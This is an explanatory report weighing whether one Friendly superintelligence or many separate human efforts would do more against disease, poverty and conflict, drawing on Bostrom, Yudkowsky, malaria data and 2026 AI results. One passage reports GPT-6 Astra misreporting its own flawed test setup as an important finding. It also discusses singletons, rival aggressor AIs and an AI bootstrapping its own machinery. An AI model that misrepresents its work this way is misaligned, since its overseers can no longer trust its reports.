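# One friendly AI or many separate human efforts: which would do more to solve the world's problems?

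## The claim and what it compares

Since the early 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that one very capable and well-designed AI would do more against disease, poverty, war and other ills than many people each working on a separate problem. They reason that people use intelligence on every problem they have, so a far more intelligent machine should help with all of them, and that if it also had the right goals, people could leave the work to it.

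The claim compares the AI with the charities, laboratories, firms and governments that work on these problems today, mostly without a common plan. Anyone can check their record, but the AI does not exist yet, which makes the comparison awkward. People on both sides make it harder by using the same few words to mean different things.

### The basic terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, explained the term "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). It refers to AI systems that can make real plans in pursuit of goals, and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The definition covers what the system does and leaves open how it works inside. It also includes systems that keep improving far past the human level. A Friendly AI's goals keep its conduct good for people even as it changes itself.

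The claim that a Friendly AI would do good is close to true by definition, because an AI that did harm would not be Friendly. Anyone who argues from it has already assumed that the hardest part of the work went well.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything the mind does, including scientific invention, sound judgement and dealing with others. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect and do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. If the definition included such groups, a critic could answer that humanity already has a superintelligence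 made up of all its scientists and institutions.

Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. An aligned AI is not necessarily Friendly. Bostrom warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. Such a machine would do what its makers intended, but this would harm everyone else.

Bostrom also introduced the term singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one only if no one else could threaten it or thwart its plans. The opposite is a multipolar world, such as today's world of rival states, in which several powerful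 actors or AIs exist and none can overrule the rest.

This report uses three more terms. The single AI is the imagined finished system, one Friendly superintelligence able to act on all major problems. The central project is the human undertaking that would build it. Separate efforts are those of many independent people, charities, firms and governments, each working on its own problem. The merits of the single AI do not automatically extend to the central project, which has staff, owners and a budget, and might fail.

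### Where the claim arose

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The founders used "singularity" to mean the moment when technology produces minds smarter than human ones. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says in its own history that it first aimed to speed up progress towards such minds. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such a machine human values would be a serious problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, which became known as "alignment" more than a decade later.

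Most of *Creating Friendly AI* is about designing goal systems. Its claim about the world's problems comes near the end, where Yudkowsky compares AI with other powerful technologies such as nanotechnology. He argues that AI is different because its builders can give it a conscience and because succeeding with it would help with any later problems. The boldest version of the claim is the "Sysop Scenario" (from "system operator"), in which one AI becomes a kind of operating system for the Solar System. It would intervene only when someone tried to coerce or abuse another person. Yudkowsky wrote that this arrangement "would obviate problems entirely".

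The same pages describe a milder version, in which trustworthy AIs take up ordinary roles in society and calm it down, with no Sysop. Yudkowsky left the AI to decide from the facts whether to have a Sysop, rather than treating a single system as a goal. If relying on one system were unsafe, a Friendly AI would favour many independent civilisations. So even in its earliest form, the case for a single system rests on predictions about what would happen with one and with many, and evidence can count against it.

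Bostrom gave the claim its general form. In the 2003 paper, he lists disease, poverty and environmental destruction among the things that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate. In the note on singletons, which a journal printed in 2006, he adds that any singleton could solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but warned that if it went bad, nobody outside it could overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, as other states can when one state goes bad.

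The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised an early objection in *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Aaronson allowed that superintelligent AI might arrive within a century, but he thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and he argued that the prospect did not remove the need to deal with war, poverty and disease in the meantime. The AI results of 2026 weaken his doubt about timing, but his second point still holds, because people who fall ill this year cannot wait for an AI that may come later.

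MIRI, which set out to create a Friendly AI, has changed its position more than anybody. It now says that its efforts failed, that alignment is not on track to be solved before companies build smarter-than-human AI, and that the default outcome is human extinction. It is campaigning against the race to build superintelligence and wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. This is not necessarily a retraction, because a person can believe both that a Friendly superintelligence would be the best thing ever to happen to humanity and that the people now trying to build a superintelligence will produce one that isn't Friendly.

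### Three questions that people run together

The debate mixes up three questions:

1. If both succeeded, which would do more good, the single AI or the separate efforts?
2. Which deserves effort now, given that either may fail?
3. If people do build advanced AI, should one project build it or several?

Malaria is a case where the answers can differ. The disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children under five, according to the World Health Organization's news release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). Nets, vaccines and preventive drugs prevented an estimated one million more deaths that year.

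If both sides succeed, separate efforts would extend to every country the malaria-free certification that WHO has already given to 47. The single AI would reach the same end, so the difference would be how soon it got there and how much else it did on the way. At the 2024 rate, eliminating malaria a year sooner would save about 610,000 lives. Separate efforts are slow at present. Cases rose by about nine million in 2024, and the death rate was more than three times the global target. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) reports that a WHO official in Kenya repeated in October 2026 that Africa had missed its milestones for both illness and deaths. An AI that could eliminate disease in general would easily win this comparison, but largely because the question assumes that it succeeds.

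A donor with money to spend this year could fund malaria prevention. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a grant of $276 million for 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. It also estimates that half of the nets would not have reached anyone without the grant. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of children in the country die before the age of five and that malaria contributes to around 56% of those deaths.

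Suppose, purely for illustration, that the central project's success would end malaria ten years sooner than separate efforts would, and that deaths would otherwise have stayed at 610,000 a year. Success would then save 6.1 million lives. Giving the same $276 million to the central project would save as many lives, on average, as spending it on nets if it raised the chance of success by 67,000 ÷ 6,100,000, or about 1.1 percentage points. If the AI would also end tuberculosis and hunger, a much smaller rise would be enough. If the money also raised the chance of a disaster, it could do more harm than good. No one has measured any of these effects on the central project's chances, whereas the estimate for nets draws on long experience of handing them out. A donor could therefore choose to buy nets even while agreeing that the single AI would do far more good.

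The history of malaria drugs suggests that there should be several AI projects. Chloroquine and sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine failed and artemisinin compounds replaced them, but WHO now reports confirmed or suspected resistance to antimalarial drugs in at least eight African countries. Doctors can expect a replacement because somebody also worked on a combination without artemisinin. If AI projects resemble drug programmes, the world will want more than one. Yudkowsky gave a reason to think they do not. If one AI after another reaches superhuman ability, each with its own idea of what is good, sooner or later one of them will be an aggressor. He guessed that in a world with so much computing power that careless methods build AI as well as careful ones do, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred. The disagreement is about whether a bad AI is like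 a failed drug, which others can replace, or like an outbreak, which spreads to everyone. The price of a net and the number of lives a perfect AI would save don't help to settle that.

### Separate efforts now use AI

People working on the world's problems can now use AI themselves, so the comparison is no longer between a superhuman machine and unaided people, as it was natural to picture in 2001. In March 2026, for example, the non-profit Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) and the company deepmirror released Drug Design for Global Health, a free web platform for scientists who work on malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases. According to MESA's *Drug Design for Global Health* (2026), the platform proposes new molecules, predicts which are most likely to succeed in the laboratory, and improves its predictions as researchers feed their results back in. Users need no training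 in machine learning.

*New Open Source AI Platform Aims to Accelerate Malaria Drug Discovery* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that a group at the University of Ghana tested the platform. It also quotes a chemist at the University of Cape Town who uses the platform to decide which compounds are worth making, and a doctoral student there who says that licences for other such tools cost too much. These are users' impressions, and the article gives no figure for time or money saved. In June 2026, the Gates Foundation made a two-year grant of about $4.8 million for a machine-learning platform to speed up drug discovery (*MMV Medicines for Malaria Venture*, 2026).

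The single AI's advantage is therefore whatever it would add to the work of many people who have the AI tools of the same period. If ever more capable systems go on sale to everyone, separate efforts will share much of the gain in research, and the case for a single AI will depend more on what many people with good tools cannot do. If the strongest systems stay inside a few companies, the gap between the two sides could widen. WHO also reports that spending on malaria in 2024 was $3.9 billion, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025, and a better tool for designing drugs does not close that kind of funding shortfall, whoever owns it.

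### What "single" can mean

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the work took 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) 88 hours. This could be counted as the work of one AI or of ten thousand, because there were thousands of agents but they had one owner and one goal.

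Other combinations are possible. The malaria platform is one program that serves many laboratories, each with its own aims. Bostrom describes a singleton with no central machine or ruler, which forms when all advanced cultures accept the same values and so act together as one agency. Even a singleton with a government at the top could hold an enormous variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Calling an AI a "superintelligence" also leaves open whether it is one machine or many. Bostrom allows that it could be a network of computers, and notes that copies of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware, though putting all the computing power into one great intellect might be more efficient.

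The meaning of "separate" is just as flexible. The two funders behind the nets for Congo relied on the same research. GiveWell investigated and recommended the grant, and the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving is paying $212 million of the cost.

The sense people have in mind matters because each carries different dangers. If every agent runs the same program, one flaw can disable or mislead all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If all the agents have one owner, that owner holds the power, even if the programs differ. A shared goal stops agents from working against each other, which is most of what people hope for from a single AI, but it would also make a mistaken goal very harmful, because all the agents would pursue it.

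A fair judgement of the claim has to start with how much the world would gain if everything went well. That depends on what one AI could add, what separate efforts already achieve, and how much of the world's trouble comes from a lack of coordination. The second question is whose wishes the AI would serve and whether people would be free under it, since they may not see a benefit they never agreed to as a benefit. The third is whether to have one project or several, which depends on which arrangement copes better with error and on who would hold the power. The fourth is how likely the central project would be to succeed at all. The question of where to put effort now comes last because it depends on all the other answers.

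## What one general problem-solver could do that separate efforts cannot

Intelligence is useful for more kinds of work than most tools are. A better drill helps only an engineer digging a well, but a machine that was far better at predicting the consequences of each choice could also help a nurse setting a dose and a minister drafting a budget.

Bostrom drew the broadest conclusion from this, that a superintelligence could "either solve or at least help us solve" almost every problem. The words "at least help" make the claim nearly impossible to refute, since a good library would also help a little with almost any problem. His stronger claim, that a superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty altogether, is the one that matters for a comparison with separate efforts.

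### The argument step by step

The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every problem takes intelligence to solve, among other things.
2. A superintelligence would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together.
3. It would therefore speed up progress in every field, and would soon develop any technology that people can now foresee.
4. Some of those technologies would each remove a whole family of problems.
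5. Machines that build things atom by atom would let the AI carry out its plans without waiting for human factories and laboratories.
6. It could therefore solve most of the world's problems sooner than anyone else could.

Steps 2 and 3 come from Bostrom's 2003 paper. The best-known example of step 4 is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky doubted that a very capable Friendly AI would choose to target cancer, though curing it is a popular aim of philanthropy. He suggested that it might be better to see the problem as biological cells not being programmable. A doctor cannot give a cell new instructions as an engineer can give them to a computer. Making cells programmable would cure cancer as a special case, along with diabetes and obesity.

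### How much rests on nanotechnology

Bostrom's list of ills that a superintelligence could eliminate applies only to a machine "equipped with advanced nanotechnology". He meant molecular manufacturing, in which molecule-sized machines would assemble products from individual atoms, but nobody has built such a system.

Steps 1 to 3 of the argument need only a superb researcher, but ending disease and poverty also requires a new way of making things, mature molecular manufacturing. Bostrom lists the elimination of ageing and disease among eight applications of this technology. The others include very powerful computers, weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, and "uploading", which means scanning a brain and running it as software. He offers two routes to an indefinite lifespan, nanomedicine and uploading, and both depend on molecular manufacturing.

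Yudkowsky described how an AI might come to build its own machinery. It would first work out how proteins fold, so that it could design proteins to do particular jobs. It would then order them from commercial laboratories, have someone mix them, and use the crude machinery that resulted to build better machinery. He guessed that this could take about a week, which would give a mind running a million times faster than a human one about 19,500 years of thinking time. He acknowledged that he had imagined the scenario, and added that a smarter mind might find a quicker route. A Friendly AI with such machinery could presumably solve any problem that can be solved "either by moving atoms or by creative thinking".

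AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has partly tested the first link. Around 2020 it learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, and molecular manufacturing did not follow. That is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool and predicting a natural protein's shape is easier than designing a working machine. The bigger problem with the one-week estimate is that it leaves time for hardly any failed experiments. Suppose the AI needed fifty rounds of making a protein and seeing what it did, at three days a round. The work would take five months, however fast the AI thought in between. That would still be very fast for chemistry, but five thousand rounds, one after another, would take about forty years, and nobody knows which number is closer to what the AI would need.

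### What problems need besides intelligence

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. The passage, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), borrows this approach from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes have run out.

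The AI Amodei had in mind, which he defines again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, from biology to writing. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator of his argument, lists five things that would still limit such a system: experiments take time, some questions need data that nobody has collected, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist a change or the law may require their involvement, and physical laws set limits that intelligence can't change.

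A small formula shows how this works. Let *I* stand for intelligence and *K* for everything else that a project needs, such as laboratories, patients and money. If neither can easily replace the other, output might be

*Y* = 2 / (1/*I* + 1/*K*).

With both inputs at 1, output is 1. Raising intelligence tenfold lifts output to 1.82, and raising it a hundredfold lifts it to 1.98. Output never reaches 2 unless *K* grows as well. The formula is only an illustration. A different one would put the ceiling elsewhere, but output has a ceiling whenever the other inputs are both necessary and fixed.

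Amodei expected intelligence to find ways round the other limits over time, and he forecast that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. Some readers found even this too cautious. They argued that an AI effort would put more thought into a subject than civilisation ever has, so it was hard to be confident that any particular bottleneck would remain. They also expected nanotechnology, or failing that a large workforce of robots, to speed up the experiments. In terms of the formula, they expected *I* to produce more *K*. This is step 5 of the argument again, and much of the dispute between optimists and sceptics is about how soon it would happen.

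François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, doubts the value of ever more intelligence for a different reason. According to the blog Noahpinion, he conjectured that intelligence is a kind of efficiency with a best possible value, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. He granted that even smart humans fall a little short of that optimum. If he is right, a superintelligence could surpass us by less than its name suggests. In 2026 an AI settled mathematical questions that the best human minds had failed to answer for decades, which is some evidence against his view, though speed and the number of attempts may explain part of that success.

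Problems differ greatly in what they lack. The table gives a rough judgement of five.

| Problem | What is mostly missing | What a far cleverer AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| An open question in mathematics | Ideas | Almost everything |
| A replacement for a failing malaria drug | Ideas, then trials | Better candidates, but people would still have to test them |
| Bed nets for a district that has none | Money | Little, unless it also made nets much cheaper |
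| The weather on a given day next year | Data of impossible precision | Very little, because tiny errors grow |
| Land that two peoples both claim | Agreement | Better proposals, without anyone's consent to them |

### A new vaccine

An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but testing whether it works usually means giving it to half of a large group and waiting to see how many people in each half fall ill.

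Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 people volunteer and half get the vaccine, that 1% of unprotected people catch the disease each year, and that the vaccine prevents 80% of cases. After a year there will be about 150 cases in the unvaccinated group and 30 in the vaccinated group, which is a convincing difference. If the disease is ten times rarer, gathering the same evidence takes ten years or ten times as many volunteers. Testing for safety also takes many volunteers when the possible harm is rare. If none of *n* vaccinated people suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial that vaccinates 15,000 people can therefore rule out a harm that affects more than one person in 5,000. To rule out one that affects more than one in 100,000, it would have to vaccinate 300,000.

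An AI can reduce the number of trials that fail, though it cannot make people fall ill faster. If one candidate in five works and each trial takes two years, a laboratory that tests one candidate at a time will need five trials on average, or ten years. If an AI raised the success rate to four in five, the average would fall to two and a half years. It might also discover a blood marker that reliably predicts protection, which later trials could measure so that they could stop early. Researchers could go faster still by deliberately infecting volunteers, but that depends more on getting permission and finding willing people than on new ideas.

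A guest on a Center for Humane Technology podcast who has worked in both biomedicine and AI policy complained that people keep repeating the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer without ever examining it. The guest favours using AI against cancer but doesn't believe that building a superintelligence is the best way to start saving lives today. The figures on clinical trials support this view for the next few years, but less so over several decades, because the savings from better drug candidates add up with every disease.

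Once the vaccine has passed its trials, someone still has to pay for it and deliver it, and malaria programmes are already short of money.

### A land dispute

Suppose two villages claim the same valley, which has a spring and some pasture. Each village divides 100 points between the spring and the pasture according to how much it values them. The first gives 70 to the spring and 30 to the pasture, while the second gives 40 to the spring and 60 to the pasture. Splitting both resources in half would leave each village with 50 points. Giving the spring to the first village and the pasture to the second would leave them with 70 and 60, so both would be better off.

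Good human mediators find trades like this one. A superintelligence could search for them across hundreds of issues, check old maps and deeds, predict how each arrangement would work in a drought, and draft the treaty. But it would depend on the villages to say honestly what they value, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

No such trade is possible if the valley holds a shrine that both villages regard as theirs alone and value above everything else. Whatever one village gains there, the other loses, so there is no clever division to find. Even a good bargain fails if either side expects the other to break it once strong enough. An AI could guard against that by punishing whoever broke the agreement. But this would depend on its power, and a ruler of ordinary intelligence with the same power could do it too.

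Bostrom argued that, to the extent that moral questions have correct answers, a superintelligence would find them more reliably than people do, and that it could also estimate how people would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time. The villages could ask it who has the better claim. But the loser would still have to accept the ruling, and a village might not accept losing its shrine just because the judge was highly intelligent.

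Abundance may do more for peace than judgement. If new technology made fresh water cheap everywhere, the spring would no longer be worth fighting over. In Yudkowsky's terms, supplying the water is a matter of moving atoms and working out the trade is a matter of creative thinking, but settling the quarrel over the shrine is neither.

### What AI achieved in 2026

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but AI systems in 2026 provided much better evidence about the early steps of the argument than anyone had in 2003. The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes question about fluid motion in September, after it had been open for roughly 90 years, and produced a version of the proof that a computer can check. TechSpot described 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, which adds up to as much as 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working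 alone.

A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model, which it had not put on sale. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had tried the model on, about 9%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

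Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of everything it tried. They put the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. A success rate of 6% or 9% is low, but these were major problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

The release also contains a case of one deep solution removing many problems. One paper concerns the zeta function, whose "zeros" determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros in only a sliver of the region where they might lie, and the model ruled them out in a quarter of it. Many theorems that had depended on assuming this result no longer need the assumption, and four other papers in the release cite it. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the result. When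 results depend on one another, an error in one can also invalidate the others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a wrong sign in one manuscript invalidated two others that used its construction.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. But skill in one field does not guarantee equal skill in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability and scored 164 on the matching index for software, three points behind its rival Claude Fable 5.1.

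The gap is wider in ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results against the checklist it would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65%. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

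In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including newer ones, met the staff standard on any task. This result is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task that a model could usually do acceptably at the first try, and a test that loses the tasks AI has mastered will tend to show AI failing. Still, a system that can settle a 90-year-old question but cannot yet plan a modest study to a research group's satisfaction is not a general problem-solver in Bostrom's sense.

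### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a computer can do it automatically if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. This makes even an unreliable solver very useful. If an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the checker will identify it.

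Without a checker, the same AI produces 500 answers, about five of them right, and nobody can tell which ones. With a slightly faulty checker, most of the answers that get through are still wrong. If it passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about 30 get through, and only about five of those are correct.

Suppose the AI has written 500 plans to end poverty in a country. The only full test of a plan is to carry it out, which takes years and puts people's livelihoods at risk. The government cannot return the country to its starting point and try the next plan. People will also disagree about what counts as success, since a plan that raises average income may ruin a region. The statement of a theorem, by contrast, is the same for everybody and is settled before the work begins. Answers in mathematics are also easy to check, so a company training a model can reward right ones automatically,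 millions of times.

Some of the benefit carries over to social problems, because a computer or a laboratory can check parts of them. A program can verify that a delivery route reaches every clinic, and an assay can show within days whether a molecule kills a parasite. An AI can also practise forecasting on past events whose outcomes it has not seen. A government would still want to run the slow, costly test at the end, even on a superintelligence's plan, unless it had good reason to trust the planner.

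### Whether there has to be one solver

Most of the October results are evidence for the value of intelligence, but only weak evidence for concentrating it. If each result took only one agent, one prompt and a few hundred dollars, hundreds of mathematicians working separately could have produced the same papers had OpenAI sold them access to the model. Navier–Stokes is a better example of what concentration can do, because it took thousands of agents working towards one goal, which few university departments could pay for.

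A single solver would have a clearer advantage in building tools that no one has a reason to build alone. Suppose a method for programming cells would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $30 million to each of ten charities, each fighting a different disease. Together they would gain $300 million, but any charity that paid for the method alone would lose $70 million. A single AI that cared about all ten diseases would build it. It could also move people's money and machines from one disease to another without negotiating, and apply a discovery about diabetes to cancer the same day.

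Human institutions have found partial ways round this. Governments pay for basic research because its benefits are spread too widely for any one charity or firm to capture. Amodei attributes much of the progress in biology to a few broad tools, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR, which let scientists measure or alter living things. These tools are early steps towards the programmable cell, and separate laboratories developed them without a central plan.

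## What separate human efforts achieve, and why

People working without a common plan have already reduced disease and poverty enormously, though progress has slowed in the last ten years.

### Child deaths and extreme poverty

In 1800 more than two in five children died before age five. By 1950 the figure was nearly one in four, and by 2024 it was one in 27, the lowest ever, as Parrou and Kraus report in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (2026). The 2024 rate amounted to 4.9 million deaths, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). At the 1950 rate, around 30 million children would die each year.

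Midwives, water engineers, chemists, farmers and vaccine makers all helped save lives without anyone directing the overall effort. Vaccines alone saved an estimated 154 million lives in fifty years. Governments also took different approaches. Rwanda trained 58,000 community health workers, four for every village, while Ethiopia has put tens of thousands of health workers on salary since 2003. Since 2000, child deaths per 1,000 births have fallen from 184 to 38 in Rwanda and from 140 to 45 in Ethiopia. Health workers don't account for the whole decline, because both countries also grew richer and Rwanda was recovering from a genocide.

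The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, after adjusting for price differences between countries. Its *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* puts their share of the world's population at about 60% in 1950 and 10% in 2025. The early figures are rough because few countries ran household surveys then, so researchers work backwards from economic growth. The number of extremely poor people fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 (World Bank, *Poverty*) to 824 million in 2024, the latest estimate (World Bank, 2026).

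Most of this fall came from economic growth in East and South Asia, so charities deserve little of the credit. The number of extremely poor people in China fell from about a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and progress outside China and India was much more modest. But the growth still counts as an achievement of separate efforts, because these include firms, farms and governments as well as charities.

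The slowdown in progress counts against separate human efforts. The decline in child mortality has been more than 60% slower since 2015 than before. In *Extreme Poverty*, Mahler (2026) calculates that if every country continues on its present path, the share of people in extreme poverty will rise to about 15% by 2050, partly because populations are growing fastest in the poorest countries. If every country matched South Korea's historical pace, the share would fall to 1.2%. South Korea's pace was exceptional and shouldn't be expected everywhere, but it shows how much a country can do with existing methods.

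Supporters of the single AI could argue that separate efforts have finished the easy part, and they may be right. Of the 43 countries that Mahler does not expect to get extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. An AI that gave better economic advice would help with some of these problems, but good advice alone can't end a civil war.

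### Most programmes do little

The long-run totals hide many failures. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, summed up two decades of research on American social programmes in an "iron law" that the best guess for a large programme's effect, before anyone measures it, is zero. A companion "stainless steel law" holds that the better the study, the more likely it is to find no effect. Weak studies often compare people who signed up for help with people who didn't, and those who signed up may have been about to improve anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the programme at random.

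Later reviews mostly agree. Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, discusses a survey of 122 randomised trials in criminal justice, including trials of job training, therapy and boot camps. Only 29 (24%) found a statistically significant benefit. The website Straight Talk on Evidence reviewed 13 large trials of entire US federal programmes, and in 11 the programme had no significant effect or a small one that soon faded. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, thought the iron law might be somewhat overstated but failures still far outnumbered successes.

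Rossi also said the laws were slightly exaggerated. Old-age pensions and public health insurance had transformed the lives of older Americans, and no one had run a rigorous trial of the pensions because everybody could see that they raised incomes. If officials test only the programmes they doubt, the trials will make social policy look worse than it is. But researchers often don't publish, or even write up, studies that find nothing, which makes it look better than it is.

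The careers adviser 80,000 Hours weighed this evidence in *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work?* and estimated that over 80% of individual projects fail to do a reasonable amount of good for their cost, and that 1–10% do harm. Whole fields such as education probably still do good on average, because a few projects succeed by a wide margin. Only 1–2% of programmes go through a randomised trial. Technology companies, which have far better data than any charity, do no better. Of some 13,000 trials of new products and strategies at Google and Microsoft, 80–90% reportedly found no significant effect.

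Projects that work differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) begins with a list of 107 health measures for poor countries. For every $1,000, the median measure saved five years of healthy life, the mean across all measures was 23 years, and the top 2.5% saved about 250. Across a range of fields, the top 2.5% looked 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median.

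These ratios exaggerate the gap. Every estimate contains some error, and the measures at the top of a list are partly there because errors made them look better than they are. After allowing for this, 80,000 Hours guessed that the best measurable options in a field are about 3 to 10 times as good as one picked at random. Moving money from average projects to the best ones would therefore multiply its effect several times without any new inventions. A single AI in charge of the money could do this, but so could any donor who read the evidence and cared about it.

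### Smallpox

Both sides can cite the eradication of smallpox. The World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, resolved to eradicate the disease in 1959 but made little progress. In 1966 it agreed on a stronger programme with $2.4 million of funding. Every country was to vaccinate at least 80% of its people with quality-assured vaccine and collect weekly case reports. Independent experts certified in December 1979 that the disease was gone. Scattered charities probably could not have done this, because any country that gave up early could have reinfected its neighbours.

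The plan's main method failed in many of the places where smallpox was most common. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, an article on what malaria programmes can learn from smallpox, describes Central Java, a province of 23 million people. A 1969 survey found that more than 95% of the population had been vaccinated, but the province still recorded over 1,700 cases that year. Nearly all were among the million or so people whom vaccinators had missed, who were not spread evenly through the population. WHO's experts responded by asking countries to aim for 100%. Local teams then raised their totals by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren, who were easy to find. Bed-net programmes in Africa have made a similar mistake, giving more nets to households that already had enough.

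Field workers found a better method. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so his team looked for people who had smallpox and vaccinated those around them. This became known as surveillance and containment. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, the hardest part in India was persuading national and state officials that it worked better than mass vaccination. At one point more than 150,000 field workers there were looking for cases, and their village searches found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

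Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, argues from the South Asian campaigns that official accounts leave out how much field managers, field workers and local communities shaped the work and its timing. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* argues that smallpox eradication would have failed without research during the campaign, which improved both the vaccine and the methods for containing outbreaks. This history supports a centre that sets a goal, pays for it and can find out if its plan is wrong, much more than one that works everything out in advance.

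A superintelligence might have thought of smallpox containment in 1959, but it would still have needed people to search villages for cases. Smallpox was an unusually good target because it caused a visible rash, it had no animal hosts and there was an effective vaccine. Rossi remarked that nobody had invented anything as effective as that vaccine for social problems.

### Many attempts at once

If most attempts fail, one remedy is to make many of them. If 20 independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

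How much separate efforts achieve depends heavily on whether others copy the ones that work, as an invented example shows. Twenty districts each try a different way of keeping girls in school, each with a 10% chance of working. If nobody copies the successes, two districts benefit on average. There is an 88% chance that at least one method works, and if every district then adopts it and it works equally well everywhere, the average rises to 17.6. A ministry that chose one method blindly and imposed it on all 20 districts would benefit only two on average, since it would have a 10% chance of helping them all. To do as well as trying and copying, it would need to choose correctly 88% of the time. Judging by the trials above, human planners are nowhere near that accurate. A superintelligence might be, and the better it could predict which methods work, the less anyone would gain from trying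 20 of them.

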